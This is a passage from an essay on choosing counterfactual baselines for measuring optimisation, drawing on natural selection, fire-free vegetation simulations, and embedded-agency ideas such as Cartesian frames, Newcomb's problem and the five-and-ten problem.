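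The divergence contains no preference ordering, so a population with A only 1% of the time would also score 0.92 bits, although its average optimisation power would be only 0.01. For the same reason, if a cold region suddenly warms, a population adapted to the cold keeps its divergence until its genes change, while log₂(Ω/Q) drops at once. Peck and Waxman treat this as a weakness of measures based only on the organisms and not on their environment.

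Hledík and colleagues apply the same formula at three levels: the state of the whole population (how common each genotype is), the genotype of one organism, and its phenotype (its observable traits). The population-level figure is always at least as large as the genotype-level one, which is at least as large as the phenotype-level one, because selection cannot specify a trait more precisely than it specifies the genes behind it. The phenotype-level figure is a useful lower limit on the other two, since the distribution of a single trait is much easier to estimate than the distribution of whole genomes.

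### What the neutral population starts with

Removing selection still leaves choices about the baseline, such as whether it includes mutation. *A general approximation for the dynamics of quantitative traits* (2015) points out that if it does, the divergence measures how far selection concentrates populations around states of high fitness. Suppose mutation usually turns A into a, so A would turn up only 10% of the time without selection. If selection raises this to 99%, the divergence is 3.2 bits. If mutation favoured A and the neutral figure were 90%, the divergence would be only 0.1 bits. A baseline that left out mutation and assumed 50% would give 0.92 bits in both cases.

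The starting point is another choice. Suppose A begins as one new copy in a population of 100, with no further mutation. Drift alone would carry it to the whole population with probability 1/100. If selection makes this certain, the information is log₂ 100, or 6.6 bits, from a site with only two variants. Peck and Waxman object to such measures because information theory suggests that a two-variant site can hold at most 1 bit. They are right that the site cannot store 6.6 bits, but the figure is still a sensible measure of how unlikely the takeover was under drift alone, given where the population began.

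*Natural selection. V. How to read the fundamental equations of evolutionary change* (2012) measures the information a population gains by comparing it before and after selection, so its baseline doesn't involve a neutral population. Suppose mutation lowers the share of A from 99% to 98.9% in each generation and selection restores it. The gain per generation is about 0.0001 bits, although only selection keeps the share of A far from 50%. The same thing happened with the watering robot, whose daily scores were zero while the plant stayed alive.

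The starting point matters most when genes interact strongly. Peck and Waxman discuss an extreme version of a standard model, in which changing any site alters the effects of all the others. A population that starts with a random genome of 5 million sites stops improving after about 17 beneficial mutations, because every further single change would lower its fitness. A common shortcut counts 2 bits for each site where selection opposes change. Here that includes every site, so the shortcut gives 10 million bits, although selection has altered only about one site in 300,000. A genome fitter than all 15 million of its one-letter neighbours is typically in about the top 15-millionth of all genomes, so log₂(Ω/Q) is about 24 bits.

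The divergence from the neutral baseline here depends heavily on whether the replays share a starting genome. If each replay starts from a different random genome, the end points are spread almost as widely with selection as without it, and the divergence is at most a few hundred bits. If every replay starts from the same genome, selection keeps the population near it, while a neutral population can eventually drift to any sequence. The divergence then approaches 10 million bits, nearly all of it from preserving a sequence that was random to begin with.

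### How fast information can accumulate

Hledík and colleagues prove an upper limit on the gain in each generation. To form the next generation, nature in effect draws N parents, or 2N if each offspring has two. Without selection, the chance of drawing genotype g equals its share of the population, x_g. With selection, it is x_g × w_g, where w_g is the genotype's fitness relative to the average. The cost of selection, C, is the divergence between these two ways of drawing a parent:

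C = the sum over all genotypes g of x_g × w_g × log₂ w_g

The population-level information can rise by at most the number of draws times the average of C. If half the population has a relative fitness of 1.1 and the other half 0.9, C is about 0.007 bits, so an asexual population of 1,000 can gain at most about 7 bits in the next generation.

Weak selection comes closest to this limit. Under the strongest possible selection, only the single organism with A breeds, and A takes over a population of 100 in one generation. The gain is 6.6 bits, but the limit is 100 times that, because selection biased all 100 draws to produce a single result, A's takeover. Earlier, the geneticist Motoo Kimura and others ignored chance and derived a much stricter limit, equal to the cost itself.

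Maintaining information also takes continued selection, because mutation constantly erodes it. In one simulation by Hledík and colleagues, each of 40 organisms had 1,000 sites with two possible variants, and each favoured variant gave a 1% advantage. Selection maintained 88 bits in total, or 0.088 bits per site, which corresponds to finding the favoured variant about 67% of the time instead of 50%. No single site looks strongly selected, but an organism with 673 favoured variants out of 1,000 would be so rare under the neutral distribution that it would score about 92 bits on Yudkowsky's measure. Without recombination, the reshuffling of genes in sexual reproduction, a population maintains less information for the same amount of selection.

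For humans, the limit would let selection add 600 million bits in a million generations, about a tenth of what the genome could hold. Hledík and colleagues think it unlikely that selection added this much, because some of it was probably strong and therefore wasteful, and some probably reversed earlier changes.

### Stasis or change as the default

Philosophers of biology have argued about what a population does when nothing acts on it. Elliott Sober answered in 1984 that it stays at Hardy–Weinberg equilibrium. In an infinitely large population that mates at random, without selection, mutation or migration, gene frequencies stay the same. If variant A makes up 70% of a gene's copies, then 49% of organisms have two copies of A, 42% have one and 9% have none, generation after generation.

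Real populations are finite, so their gene frequencies drift. Robert Brandon argued in 2006 that change is therefore the default, and that staying the same needs a cause. Daniel McShea and Brandon went further in their 2010 book, proposing a "zero-force evolutionary law" that variety increases on average wherever there is variation and heredity, unless forces or constraints prevent it. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Biology's First Law* recounts their comparison to a new picket fence, whose pickets gradually collect different stains and chips. They use "complexity" to mean only variety among parts, so the law doesn't predict that eyes will appear.

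In *Puzzles for ZFEL, McShea and Brandon's zero force evolutionary law*, Barrett, Clatterbuck and colleagues (2012) argue that McShea and Brandon's book does not adequately answer an apparent counterexample. In the counterexample, a population starts with equal numbers of the variants A and a, and has no selection, mutation or migration. Drift will eventually eliminate one of the variants, so variety falls. McShea and Brandon reply that the absence of mutation is a constraint, which puts the case outside their law. But they also count mutation as a force, so no population can meet the law's conditions, whether it has mutation or not. Variety does grow across a thousand such populations, since about half end up with only A and half with only a, but McShea and Brandon meant the law to hold within each population as well.

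Barrett and colleagues propose a law of stasis instead, in which nothing changes if there is no selection, drift, mutation or migration. Luque (2016) defends a similar principle in *The Principle of Stasis*. Brandon had treated drift as part of being a finite population. Luque answers that we can leave drift out of a model by making the population infinite, just as physicists leave out gravity. Drift also explains too much to be a mere background condition. For example, it may have allowed useless DNA to build up in the genomes of plants and animals.

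Stasis is the wrong baseline for measuring selection, though it may well be the better starting point for a theory with many causes. If the population that began with equal numbers ends up with only A, that outcome has a probability of zero under stasis, so selection's score is infinite. Under drift the probability is 1/2 and the score is 1 bit. A world that differs from ours only in lacking selection still has drift, whether or not we call drift its default state. As Luque notes, geneticists testing for selection in DNA first calculate what to expect from drift and then look for departures from it.

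In 1947 R. A. Fisher and E. B. Ford argued that gene frequencies in a population of scarlet tiger moths had changed too much from year to year for drift to be responsible. Sewall Wright replied that they had no population sizes for the years with the significant changes. If a variant makes up 10% of copies, a rise to 13% in one generation is 4.5 standard deviations under drift alone with 1,000 breeding moths, but only one with 50. Without the population size, nobody can tell how unusual the change would have been without selection.

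### Whether selection is something that could be absent

A more basic objection is that selection is not a cause at all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces this view to two 2002 papers, one by Denis Walsh, Tim Lewens and André Ariew and the other by Mohan Matthen and Ariew. On this view, individual births and deaths have causes, and selection and drift only summarise those births and deaths across the population. If so, asking what would happen without selection is like trying to remove the average from a set of exam marks without changing any of the marks.

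Several philosophers reply that we can intervene on these processes, and that interventions are how we recognise causes. Kenneth Reisman and Patrick Forber cite a 1957 experiment in which populations with fewer founders ended up differing more from one another. The experiment is evidence about drift rather than selection, and critics object that the experimenters changed the number of founders, not drift itself.

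A better case for the baseline is a population of land snails with yellow, pink or brown shells. Birds eat the snails that stand out against the ground. If colour-blind birds replaced these birds, shell colour might no longer affect which snails survived, though the snails would still differ in colour and still die. This comparison changes the causes of individual deaths, so it can be used to measure selection's effect even if selection is a summary of what happens to individuals rather than a force.

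The objection does show that "no fitness differences" is an ambiguous instruction, like setting total cholesterol to medium. If we made the birds colour-blind, they might catch fewer snails, which would leave a larger population and weaker drift. If we instead made every snail colour equally conspicuous, the population might shrink. Hledík and colleagues avoid this ambiguity by holding the population size constant.

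### What selection has already built

A neutral population still copies its DNA accurately, grows bodies and, in many species, reproduces sexually. Past selection shaped all of these traits. The Hardy–Weinberg equilibrium also depends on past selection, because it assumes two copies of each gene and sexual reproduction, which both evolved. The neutral baseline therefore removes selection only from a certain date onwards.

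The choice of date matters because adaptation decays once selection stops. Suppose our site has A 99% of the time and mutates in each direction with probability 1 in 10,000 per generation. The table compares a population still under selection with one where selection stopped some time ago.

| Time since selection stopped | Chance of A without selection | Information due to continued selection |
|---|---|---|
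| 1 generation | 98.99% | Almost 0 |
| 1,000 generations | 90% | 0.10 bits |
| 10,000 generations | 57% | 0.74 bits |
| Indefinitely long | 50% | 0.92 bits |

A breeder who wants to know whether one season without selection would harm a crop needs the first row. The last row is for someone who wants to know how much of the site's present state depends on selection at any time.

When mutation is equally likely in every direction, the neutral distribution eventually becomes uniform over all genomes, so the neutral baseline becomes a random genome. Researchers can then use random DNA instead of waiting for the decay. They have put it in front of genes in yeast and in the bacterium *E. coli* and measured how active the genes became, which gives an approximate neutral distribution of gene activity.

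For a whole organism, however, the limit is impossible. A mutation that stops an organism copying its DNA leaves it without offspring, which is a fitness difference. A population with no fitness differences would need organisms that could reproduce without working cellular machinery. The mathematical model fills all N places in every generation regardless. A breeder could imitate the model for a while by choosing parents at random, but this would fail once all the chosen parents were sterile. Left unaided, the damaged population would die out, and the baseline would contain no organisms to compare.

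The neutral baseline is therefore most reliable over short periods, or for traits that an organism can lose and still breed, such as the colour of a snail's shell. It is less reliable for the enzymes that copy DNA, which an organism needs in order to breed.

### An optimiser spread over the planet

One could instead try to remove the place where selection happens. In draft notes on optimisation, Altair calls evolution a non-localised optimiser. If someone destroyed all life on any particular square mile of the Earth's surface, the biosphere would eventually fill it again. The same would be true if they destroyed almost all life on the planet, though the recovery would take longer. (Altair's notes propose to locate other optimisers by disturbing one part of a system at a time.)

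Removal therefore has the same problem here as with the two watering robots. If we delete the life in any one square mile, life from neighbouring areas replaces it and the long-run difference is almost nothing, so each square mile scores about zero. Deleting all life at once makes an enormous difference, but it removes inheritance, mutation and drift along with selection.

Altair's example is also weaker evidence about selection than about life. Seeds from a neutral population would still blow onto the bare ground and grow, as long as the plants could still reproduce. To test whether selection had returned too, one would have to introduce plants badly suited to the soil and see whether their descendants became better suited to it.

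## Forest fires: a process with no controls to set to zero

A forest fire is easier to locate than natural selection because it starts in one place, spreads along a visible front and eventually goes out. But like selection, it has no output channel, so there is no signal to replace with a null action or noise.

Altair and the commenter who had proposed random output as the baseline disagreed about forest fires. Altair counted them as optimisers because they reliably turn forests into burnt ones. The commenter was glad that fires did not fit the scheme, because a concept that covered everything would probably be too broad.

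The commenter's scheme applies to systems that select from a set of options. A fire has no options, which is a good reason not to call it an agent, but it can still push very different forests towards the same kind of end state. In the comments on Altair's draft introduction, a reader later suspected that a solar flare would qualify as an optimisation process. Altair agreed that it probably would, since optimisation is a weaker notion than agency and also covers balls that roll into basins. The draft adds that the ordering of states need not be anybody's preference, so ranking burnt above unburnt is legitimate.

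In Dovetail's *Defining optimization*, Altair accepts that this lets in some trivial optimisers, and says that the interesting ones are agents. A fire is a less trivial case than a table that counts as an optimiser for staying exactly as it is, because we can name the fire's target before we know which forest will burn. But the commenter's worry about breadth has some force. Rotting also turns most of the wood into carbon dioxide over a few decades, so if a fire is an optimiser for that reason, the fungus that rots a log is one too.

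### Counting carbon and comparing rates

Altair suggested measuring a fire by the number of carbon-based molecules it turns into carbon dioxide. This total isn't compared with a baseline, so it includes carbon that would have reached the air without the fire.

Li, Bond-Lamberty and Levis (2014), in *Quantifying the role of fire in the Earth system*, simulated the world's land through the 20th century with and without fire. Fires released an average of 1.9 billion tonnes of carbon a year, but without fire the land gained only 1.0 billion tonnes a year more. Changes in growth, decay and land clearing on burnt ground offset the other 0.9 billion. Landry and Matthews, in *Fire vs. fossil fuel combustion*, point out that fire only moves carbon among the pools where it already circulates, whereas burning coal or oil adds carbon to those pools. Altair's total still includes the carbon that regrowing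 forests take back.

The commenter eventually proposed a measure too, which compares the rate of oxidation under a flame with the average rate over all surfaces in some reference class, including those on fire. Unlike the carbon count, this measure distinguishes burning from rotting, because it takes speed into account. But the result depends heavily on the reference class. Suppose the reference class is the forest itself, and a burning surface oxidises a million times as fast as an unburnt one. When 1% of the forest is alight, the rate under the flames is about 100 times the average. As the fire spreads to the whole forest, this ratio falls to 1, because the average rises to match the rate under the flames.

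A larger reference class, such as all the land on Earth, would avoid this. The commenter thought that choosing the class was simply part of defining the process, and that people should choose whatever helps them understand the world. People can invent a measure for fires because they already know what fires do, but Altair wanted a method that an algorithm could apply to any process.

Neither measure estimates what would have happened to this particular forest without the fire. Flames are also more likely to reach dry places than wet ones, so the average surface is a poor guide to what would have happened to the burnt surfaces.

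### Four ways to have no fire

Suppose lightning starts a fire in July that burns down a forest. "Without the fire" could mean that there was no spark, there was no fuel, somebody put the flames out, or nothing could burn. In the invented example below, the outcome is that the forest has burnt at least once by a given date.

| What "no fire" means | Chance of burning by autumn | Score | Chance of burning within 50 years | Score |
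|---|---|---|---|---|
| The lightning misses | 1/16 | 4 bits | 15/16 | 0.09 bits |
| Someone cleared the brush and dead wood in spring | 1/64 | 6 bits | 7/8 | 0.19 bits |
| A crew puts the flames out within an hour | 1/32 | 5 bits | 15/16 | 0.09 bits |
| Nothing can burn | 0 | Infinite | 0 | Infinite |

If the lightning misses, the fuel remains and another spark will probably ignite it. That next spark is a backup, like the old robot in the cupboard, so over 50 years the July fire gets almost no credit for the forest having burnt. It mainly determined when the forest burnt. The later fire might also be worse. Li, Lawrence and colleagues (2025), in *The Fire Modeling Intercomparison Project (FireMIP) for CMIP7*, link the recent rise in extreme fires mainly to a changing climate, but in some regions also to fuel that built up during years of fire suppression.

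Removing the fuel works for longer, until the brush grows back. It is also hard to do completely, because much of the fuel is the trees and other plants that make up the forest. Removing everything that could burn would leave bare ground, which is worse than a fire that leaves some trees alive.

Fire suppression tends to remove some fires and not others. *Climate change and fire effects on a prairie–woodland ecotone* describes a simulation in which suppression begins in 1941, roughly when firefighting in the United States became effective, and works only on fires below a certain intensity. A baseline of this kind therefore excludes only the weaker fires. Grassland fires rarely passed the threshold. In the woods, small differences in intensity decided which places burned, which produced a patchwork of areas with different fire histories.

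Only a world where combustion is impossible guarantees an unburnt forest, and creating one requires a change to chemistry or to the air. Lowering the oxygen level would prevent fire, but oxygen also drives photorespiration, in which plants lose some of the carbon they have just captured. Plants in the comparison world would therefore grow differently even where fire was never likely. A model can separate the two effects, though nobody could do so in a real atmosphere. In one set of simulations in *Combined effects of photorespiration and fire strongly regulate atmospheric oxygen levels*, only fire responded to the oxygen level, and raising oxygen from today's level to 35% of the air cut global forest cover and biomass by about 45%.

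### Switching off fire everywhere

The backup problem disappears if the question is about fire in general, since removing all fires removes the later ones too. Ecologists study this larger question with global vegetation models, which use the climate and soil in each square of a map to calculate what will grow there.

In 2005 Bond, Woodward and Midgley published the first global study of how far fire keeps vegetation from becoming what the climate would allow. They ran a model with fire switched off, checked the results against long-running field experiments that kept fire out of plots of land, and compared the results with satellite maps of actual tree cover. Without fire, closed forest would cover 56% of vegetated grid squares instead of 27%. Most of the new forest would replace tropical grassland and savanna, especially in Africa and South America.

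Gitta Lasslop and colleagues (2020) later found a much smaller effect when they compared runs with and without fire in seven models. According to the University of Reading's account, written by a co-author, fire reduces tree cover and the carbon stored in vegetation by about 10%, compared with about 50% in the earlier study. The reduction in tree cover ranged from 3% to 25% across the models.

The co-author attributes the difference to farming and other human land use in the newer runs, which already reduces fire. Fields and roads break up the fuel, so there is less fire to switch off. The two studies therefore disagree partly because their simulated worlds differ even with fire switched on. They also report different quantities. A square of fairly dense woodland can count as new closed forest after only a slight rise in tree cover.

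*Fire, environmental and anthropogenic controls on pantropical tree cover*, which analysed only the tropics, also found that fire reduces tree cover only slightly. But it averaged over squares of half a degree, about 55 kilometres across at the equator. If the same patches within a square burn every year, fire could keep them almost treeless while barely changing the square's average. That would make the result consistent with the field experiments, where keeping fire out does change tree cover.

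The July lightning mostly affected timing, but removing fire for a while may be enough to change a landscape permanently. *Fire forbids fifty-fifty forest* reports that fires across the tropics become much rarer once tree cover passes about 40%, and that intermediate tree cover is also rare. In its model, a landscape near the threshold is unstable. A savanna that escaped fire for long enough could cross the threshold and go on to become forest, even after sparks returned.

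### What the modellers held fixed

The models include no cause for the absence of fire. In most cases the programmer sets the burned area to zero at every step, which is an intervention in Pearl's sense, and leaves the rest of the code alone. Lightning still strikes and dead wood still piles up, but nothing burns. The closest match in the table is the last row, but without the change to the air.

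The protocol behind the seven-model study, by Rabin, Melton and colleagues (2017), in *The Fire Modeling Intercomparison Project (FireMIP), phase 1*, lists what the "world without fire" shares with the ordinary run. Climate, carbon dioxide, lightning, population and land use all follow the same history from 1700 to 2013. Each of these choices affects the answer:

- **Climate.** Forests return water to the air and smoke blocks sunlight, so a world without fire would have different weather. In these runs it has exactly the same droughts as ours.
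- **People.** Farmers clear the same land in the same year, although many of them actually cleared it by burning. Fields stay fields, so no forest can return there.
- **Plant types.** Several of the project's models ran with the area of each plant type fixed. In those models trees can grow bigger, but grassland cannot turn into forest. The 2014 carbon study had the same restriction, which rules out the main change in the 2005 study.
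- **Grazing.** The standard inputs include pasture but no herds of wild animals. Bond (2005), in *Large parts of the world are brown or black*, treats large herbivores and fire as the two main consumers that can keep vegetation below what the climate allows. Without fire, some savannas might stay open because animals ate the grass and seedlings instead.

The date of the switch also matters. The 2014 study turned fire off in 1900, in a world that fire had already shaped, and ran for a century. Simulations with a Canadian climate model suggest that the world's vegetation takes 150 to 200 years to settle at its new carbon level, and the land keeps gaining carbon until then. Once the forests are as dense as they can get, decay will return carbon as fast as growth removes it, and in a steady climate the yearly difference between the two worlds will fall to about zero. The extra billion tonnes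 a year therefore applies to the first century after the switch, while the lasting effect is the larger amount of carbon stored in the trees.

The newest design removes some of these restrictions. Li and colleagues' 2025 protocol, for the next round of an international comparison of climate models, lets the atmosphere, oceans and sea ice respond to the absence of fire. It also requires each model to stabilise without fire before the run begins in 1850. Because tiny differences in the starting conditions can affect a simulated climate for decades, the protocol strongly recommends at least three runs of each experiment.

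### What a simulator settles

A simulator greatly reduces two of the earlier difficulties. The programmer doesn't have to find a null action for fire, because a burned area of zero means the same thing whatever its label. The programmer also doesn't have to guess how the rest of the world would react, as long as the model contains equations for it.

Someone must still choose the variable, and the 2025 protocol offers several comparison worlds besides the one without fire. In one, fires burn as usual but their smoke particles disappear. In another, fires from 2022 to 2060 stay at their 2001–2020 average. The second is the right baseline for a government that wants to know how much harm the expected *change* in fire will do. Fire keeps savannas open with or without that change, so the comparison doesn't count this effect.

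The equations may also be wrong. Rabin and colleagues report that replacing one set of wind data with another cut the burned area in one model by about 27%. Models also differ on whether fire smoke warms or cools the planet overall. Field experiments provide a partial check, but an unburnt plot still receives seeds, smoke and rain from a world where fires burn.

These simulations start with today's plants, including tropical grasses, and remove fire, so they don't show what the world would be like if fire had never existed. Fire is about as old as land plants, which appeared roughly 400 million years ago, and many plants have evolved to live with it. In BioEd Online's *Fire shapes global vegetation*, Bond warned that trying to eliminate fire now would destroy ecosystems that have existed for millions of years. Bond, Woodward and Midgley think fire helped the tropical grasses spread into forested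 regions, beginning six to eight million years ago. If fire had never existed, there might have been far less savanna for the forest to replace.

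## When the optimiser is part of the world being described

A programmer can set the variable for burned area in a fire model to zero, but the real world has no such variable for a robot, because the robot's matter obeys the same laws as the floor under it. That is why Altair saw problems with descriptions of the world that include the agent and with those that leave it out.

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) illustrates the difference with two characters. Alexei plays a video game, which he sees only through a screen and affects only through a controller. The game is a function from button presses to pixels, so asking what would happen if he pressed nothing just means trying another input. Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to change. Her decision is one more fact about that world, so there is no function that takes it as an input. The paper calls agents like Alexei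 dualistic and agents like Emmy embedded.

Their main example of a dualistic agent is AIXI, a theoretical design by Marcus Hutter that considers every computable environment. AIXI is not computable, so none of those environments can contain it. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) try to prove as theorems the ways AIXI is commonly said to fail as an embedded agent. They focus on a variant that predicts its own actions as well as its observations.

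A dualistic description misses any impact the agent has outside its output channel. For example, the tidying robot also warms the room and blocks the doorway. If the description includes only the robot's commands, an idle robot looks the same as an absent one, and the difference between 5 bits and 4 bits in the earlier example disappears.

If the description includes the robot, a world without it must differ from ours in some other way. Some matter is missing, or the past went differently, or a law of nature fails for a moment, as in Lewis's small miracle. We must also decide which outcomes in one world match which outcomes in the other.

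One remedy is to rank only coarse outcomes, such as "tidy" and "untidy". Bagiński's version ranks only states of the environment, partly because an agent could otherwise improve its score by changing its own internal state. But this remedy doesn't help if the outcome concerns the agent itself. A world without the robot has no chance of containing a working robot tomorrow, so the robot would score infinity for not breaking down.

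### Splitting the world into agent and environment

Bagiński writes the split as W ≃ A × E. Each state of the world W pairs the agent's internal state, from A, with the state of everything else, from E. The reference-agent baseline replaces only the agent's part. But we can split the same world in several ways, and each gives a different default.

Suppose a machine sorts parcels into eight bins and always picks the right one. A scanner reads the address and narrows the choice to a pair of bins, and a controller then chooses between the two. We use random choice as the baseline. If the agent is only the controller, the default chance of success is 1/2 and the score is 1 bit. If the agent is the scanner and controller together, the chance is 1/8 and the score is 3 bits. If it is only the scanner, the chance is 1/4 and the score is 2 bits.

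Jiang (2019), in *On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary*, found the same dependence in reinforcement learning. If a program processes an agent's observations before the agent uses them, we can count the program as part of the agent or part of the environment. The choice generally changes the optimal value function, which gives the most reward the agent can expect after each action. Jiang instead used weaker conditions that do not depend on the boundary. Avoiding this dependence is harder for a default distribution, because we need to know what to replace before we can calculate the distribution.

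*Cartesian Frames* (Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild, 2021) describes these splits precisely. A Cartesian frame has a set A of options for the agent, a set E of possible environments, and a rule that gives the resulting world, a·e, for each option a and environment e. We can draw it as a table with one row for each option and one column for each environment. We impose the split on the possible worlds, so the same worlds can have many frames.

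Externalising moves some of the agent's choices into the environment. The whole parcel machine has eight options, because the scanner chooses one of four pairs and the controller chooses one of the two options in that pair. If we externalise the scanner's choice, the agent has two options left, and each column must now specify both the scanner's choice and the address on the parcel.

A frame does not specify which option the agent takes or how likely each environment is. Garrabrant and colleagues leave probabilities for later work. To get a default distribution, someone must therefore add a probability for each column and pick a row a₀ to represent the agent doing nothing:

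p(w) = the total probability of all environments e for which a₀·e = w

The theory gives no row this special role. It also treats a frame with duplicate rows as equivalent to the same frame without them, which is a problem for a random baseline. If one of three options succeeds and the other two are identical failures, a random choice succeeds 1/3 of the time. Merging the duplicates raises this to 1/2, so the score for success falls from 1.6 bits to 1 bit.

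*Introduction to Cartesian Frames* includes an example in which the agent may never exist. The example is a table whose rows are the agent's choices and whose columns are environments. The agent can carry an umbrella or not, and the weather can be rainy or sunny. In a third environment, a meteor hits the Earth before the agent is born, so every row gives the same world. The agent's nonexistence is therefore a column rather than a row, which is where being idle would appear. Using such a column as a baseline doesn't require defining a null action, but this one would be a poor choice because the meteor removes much more than the agent. A better column would change only whether the agent came into existence.

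### Whether the boundary is arbitrary

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that we can measure a system's agency only relative to a chosen "reference frame". The frame specifies where the system's boundary lies, which causal variables show whether it is the source of its actions, what counts as a meaningful goal, and which changes in behaviour count as adapting. They illustrate the choice of boundary with Niels Bohr's example of a person holding a stick, where the stick can count as part of the person or part of the surroundings.

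Abel and colleagues call these choices arbitrary, but their argument is philosophical, and they leave a formal proof for later. The argument shows that several boundaries can be reasonable, but not that all of them are equally good. A company deciding whether to replace the parcel machine's controller needs the 1-bit score, and one deciding whether to replace the whole machine needs the 3-bit score. A boundary through the middle of a motor would probably help neither. Abel and colleagues suggest that we might choose a frame by how well it predicts or explains behaviour.

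*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents roughly as systems that would adapt their policy if their actions influenced the world differently. We can get some evidence of this by experiment, changing what the actions do and seeing whether the policy changes too. The result still depends on the variables in the model. MacDermott et al. point out that the paper's algorithm can find an agent in one version of a causal model and none in another, though the two differ only in whether the modeller has labelled some of the variables as mechanisms.

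Many recent formal models assume a boundary. *Viability Space Decomposition* (2026) divides a fully determined system into agents and a shared environment. *Toward a Physical Theory of Intelligence* (2026) connects the two sides through "port" variables at a chosen boundary and scale. Other models put the agent inside the environment. In *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care* (2025), the agent's sensors, policy and actuators are part of the environment's state, and in *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (2025), the environment simulates the agent. Including the agent avoids the false description that worried Altair, but someone still has to specify which parts of the state belong to it.

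Two other proposals base their answer on how the system is organised. *A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency* (2026) treats the body and its surroundings as one system and identifies the agent with a higher-level law inside it. Removing that law would leave the body in place, so the baseline would resemble one where the agent idles. *A Matter of Time* (2026) bases autonomy on a system's ability to regenerate the constraints that keep it going. A living cell does this, but a tidying robot that cannot repair itself apparently does not, so this criterion would not help us find the robot's boundary.

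### Atoms, computations and algorithms

Even if we agree on a boundary, we can change what is inside it in at least three ways. We can delete the agent's atoms, halt its computation, or suppose that its algorithm gives a different output. Deleting or halting the agent directly changes one object, but supposing a different output also changes the output of every copy of the algorithm and every accurate prediction of that output.

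In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) compare this to two calculators on opposite sides of the world. Both show 7336 for 6288 + 1048, although neither affects the other. If we suppose the sum had a different answer, we must also suppose that both displays would be different, whereas damaging one calculator changes only its own display. Not every similarity works this way. If both calculators happen to be pink, painting one green would not change the other's colour.

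They apply the idea to Newcomb's problem, in which an agent may take one or both of two boxes. Box A contains $1,000. Box B contains $1,000,000 if a predictor expected the agent to take only box B, and nothing otherwise. The predictor is right 99% of the time and has already left. Suppose the agent takes only box B and finds the million. The table compares this outcome with four alternatives, each of which changes something after the prediction.

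| What we change | Chance that box B is full | Score for box B being full | Chance that the agent gets at least $1,000,000 | Score for getting it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the agent's atoms | 1 | 0 bits | 0 | Infinite |
| Halt its computation | 1 | 0 bits | 0 | Infinite |
| Make its body take both boxes | 1 | 0 bits | 1 | 0 bits |
| Make its algorithm return "take both" | 1/100 | 6.6 bits | 1/100 | 6.6 bits |

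If we delete the agent after the prediction, the million stays in box B with nobody to collect it, so deletion gives the agent no credit for the box being full. If the algorithm had returned "take both", the predictor would probably have foreseen this and left the box empty, so the algorithm gets 6.6 bits of credit. Deleting the agent before the prediction would not give the same result, because there would be nobody to predict.

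Copies of an agent raise the question of how to share credit. In another of Yudkowsky and Soares's cases, an agent and its psychological twin each choose to cooperate or defect. They get $1,000,000 each if both cooperate and $1,000 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing. If both cooperate, the total is $2,000,000. Changing one agent's act to defection lowers that total by $999,000, while changing the output of their shared algorithm, so that both defect, lowers it by twice as much, $1,998,000.

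We could therefore credit each agent's act with $999,000 or credit the shared algorithm once with $1,998,000. Crediting each agent with the larger amount would count the same money twice. To decide whether to unplug one of two identical robots, we should change only that robot, but to measure how much depends on their program, we should change it in both.

Programs that are similar but not identical are harder cases. Demski and Garrabrant mention the idea that an agent's control over a model of itself should fall as the logical correlation between them weakens, but they don't know how this would work. Without a rule for how much control falls, the third kind of change does not fully specify a comparison world.

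### The five-and-ten problem

Supposing that a deterministic program had returned a different output also creates a logical problem, because the program and its input determine the output. If a program returns 5 on a certain input, it is a contradiction to suppose that the same program, run correctly on that input, returns 10.

Demski and Garrabrant show how this can mislead a program that reasons about itself. The program must return 5 or 10, and it receives that many dollars. It searches for a proof of a statement of the form "if I return 5, I get x, and if I return 10, I get y". If it finds a proof in which x is larger than y, it returns 5, and otherwise it returns 10. With enough time to search, it always takes the $5, even though it could have had $10.

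The reason lies in a statement P that looks false: "if the program returns 5, it gets 5, and if it returns 10, it gets 0".

1. Suppose that P has a proof. The program will eventually find it and return 5.
2. It then gets 5, so the first half of P is true. The second half is true as well, because it concerns what happens if the program returns 10, which it does not. Standard logic counts any "if" statement as true when its condition is false.
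3. So if P has a proof, P is true, and the program can prove this fact.
4. Löb's theorem states that whenever we can prove "if P has a proof, P is true", we can prove P itself. So P has a proof, and the program finds it and takes the $5.

Step 2 shows why such statements cannot be used to define a baseline. Once the program returns 5, "if it returns 10, it gets 0" and "if it returns 10, it gets a million" are both true in the logical sense. A default distribution based on them could be anything, and so could the score. Conditional probability does not help if we are certain of the output, because the condition then has probability zero and the result is 0/0.

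Adding a little uncertainty makes the calculation possible, but it can still give a bad answer. In an example from Yudkowsky and Soares, an agent chooses between $1 and $100. Very rarely, a cosmic ray reverses its choice, and it must then pay $1,000 for a hospital check-up. If the agent nearly always takes the $1, a cosmic ray has probably struck whenever it takes the $100. Taking the $100 therefore seems to lose $900, so the agent keeps taking the $1. *a possible resolution to spurious counterfactuals* likewise argues that we should not infer the value of an option from the fact that the agent chose it.

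One could instead make the agent choose at random now and then, and record what happens. Demski and Garrabrant object that a rare random act can have different results from a regular policy. In their example, an agent applies for a job as a security guard, and the interviewer can read its source code. The interviewer might overlook a one-off random theft but would not hire an agent that steals as a policy, so the experiment measures the effect of changing one act, not the effect of changing the algorithm.

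An outside observer has an easier task than the program. In the five-and-ten problem, we can replace the program with one that always returns 10 and see that the replacement gets $10. As Demski and Garrabrant point out, we can do this only because we have divided the universe into an agent and "the rest of the universe with a hole for the agent". If the universe also contains copies and predictors, there may be several holes, and we must decide which to fill.

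Yudkowsky and Soares admit that they have no satisfactory account of reasoning about logically impossible outputs. They consider this a technical difficulty rather than a philosophical one, because mathematicians already reason about claims that may turn out to be contradictory. *two alternatives to logical counterfactuals* rejects logical counterfactuals and proposes two replacements. One is that there is no fact about what would have happened, only uncertainty before the agent acts. On this view, an observer who had already worked out the program's output would have no alternative output to use as a baseline.

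The other is that if the agent had acted differently, its source code would have been different too, so the programmers would have written something else. This avoids the contradiction, but it is the kind of back-tracking argument that Lewis's recipe excludes, and the world it describes is close to one where nobody built this agent. A commenter objected that the most likely world with different code might be very unlike ours, so we would learn little from it about the choice at hand.

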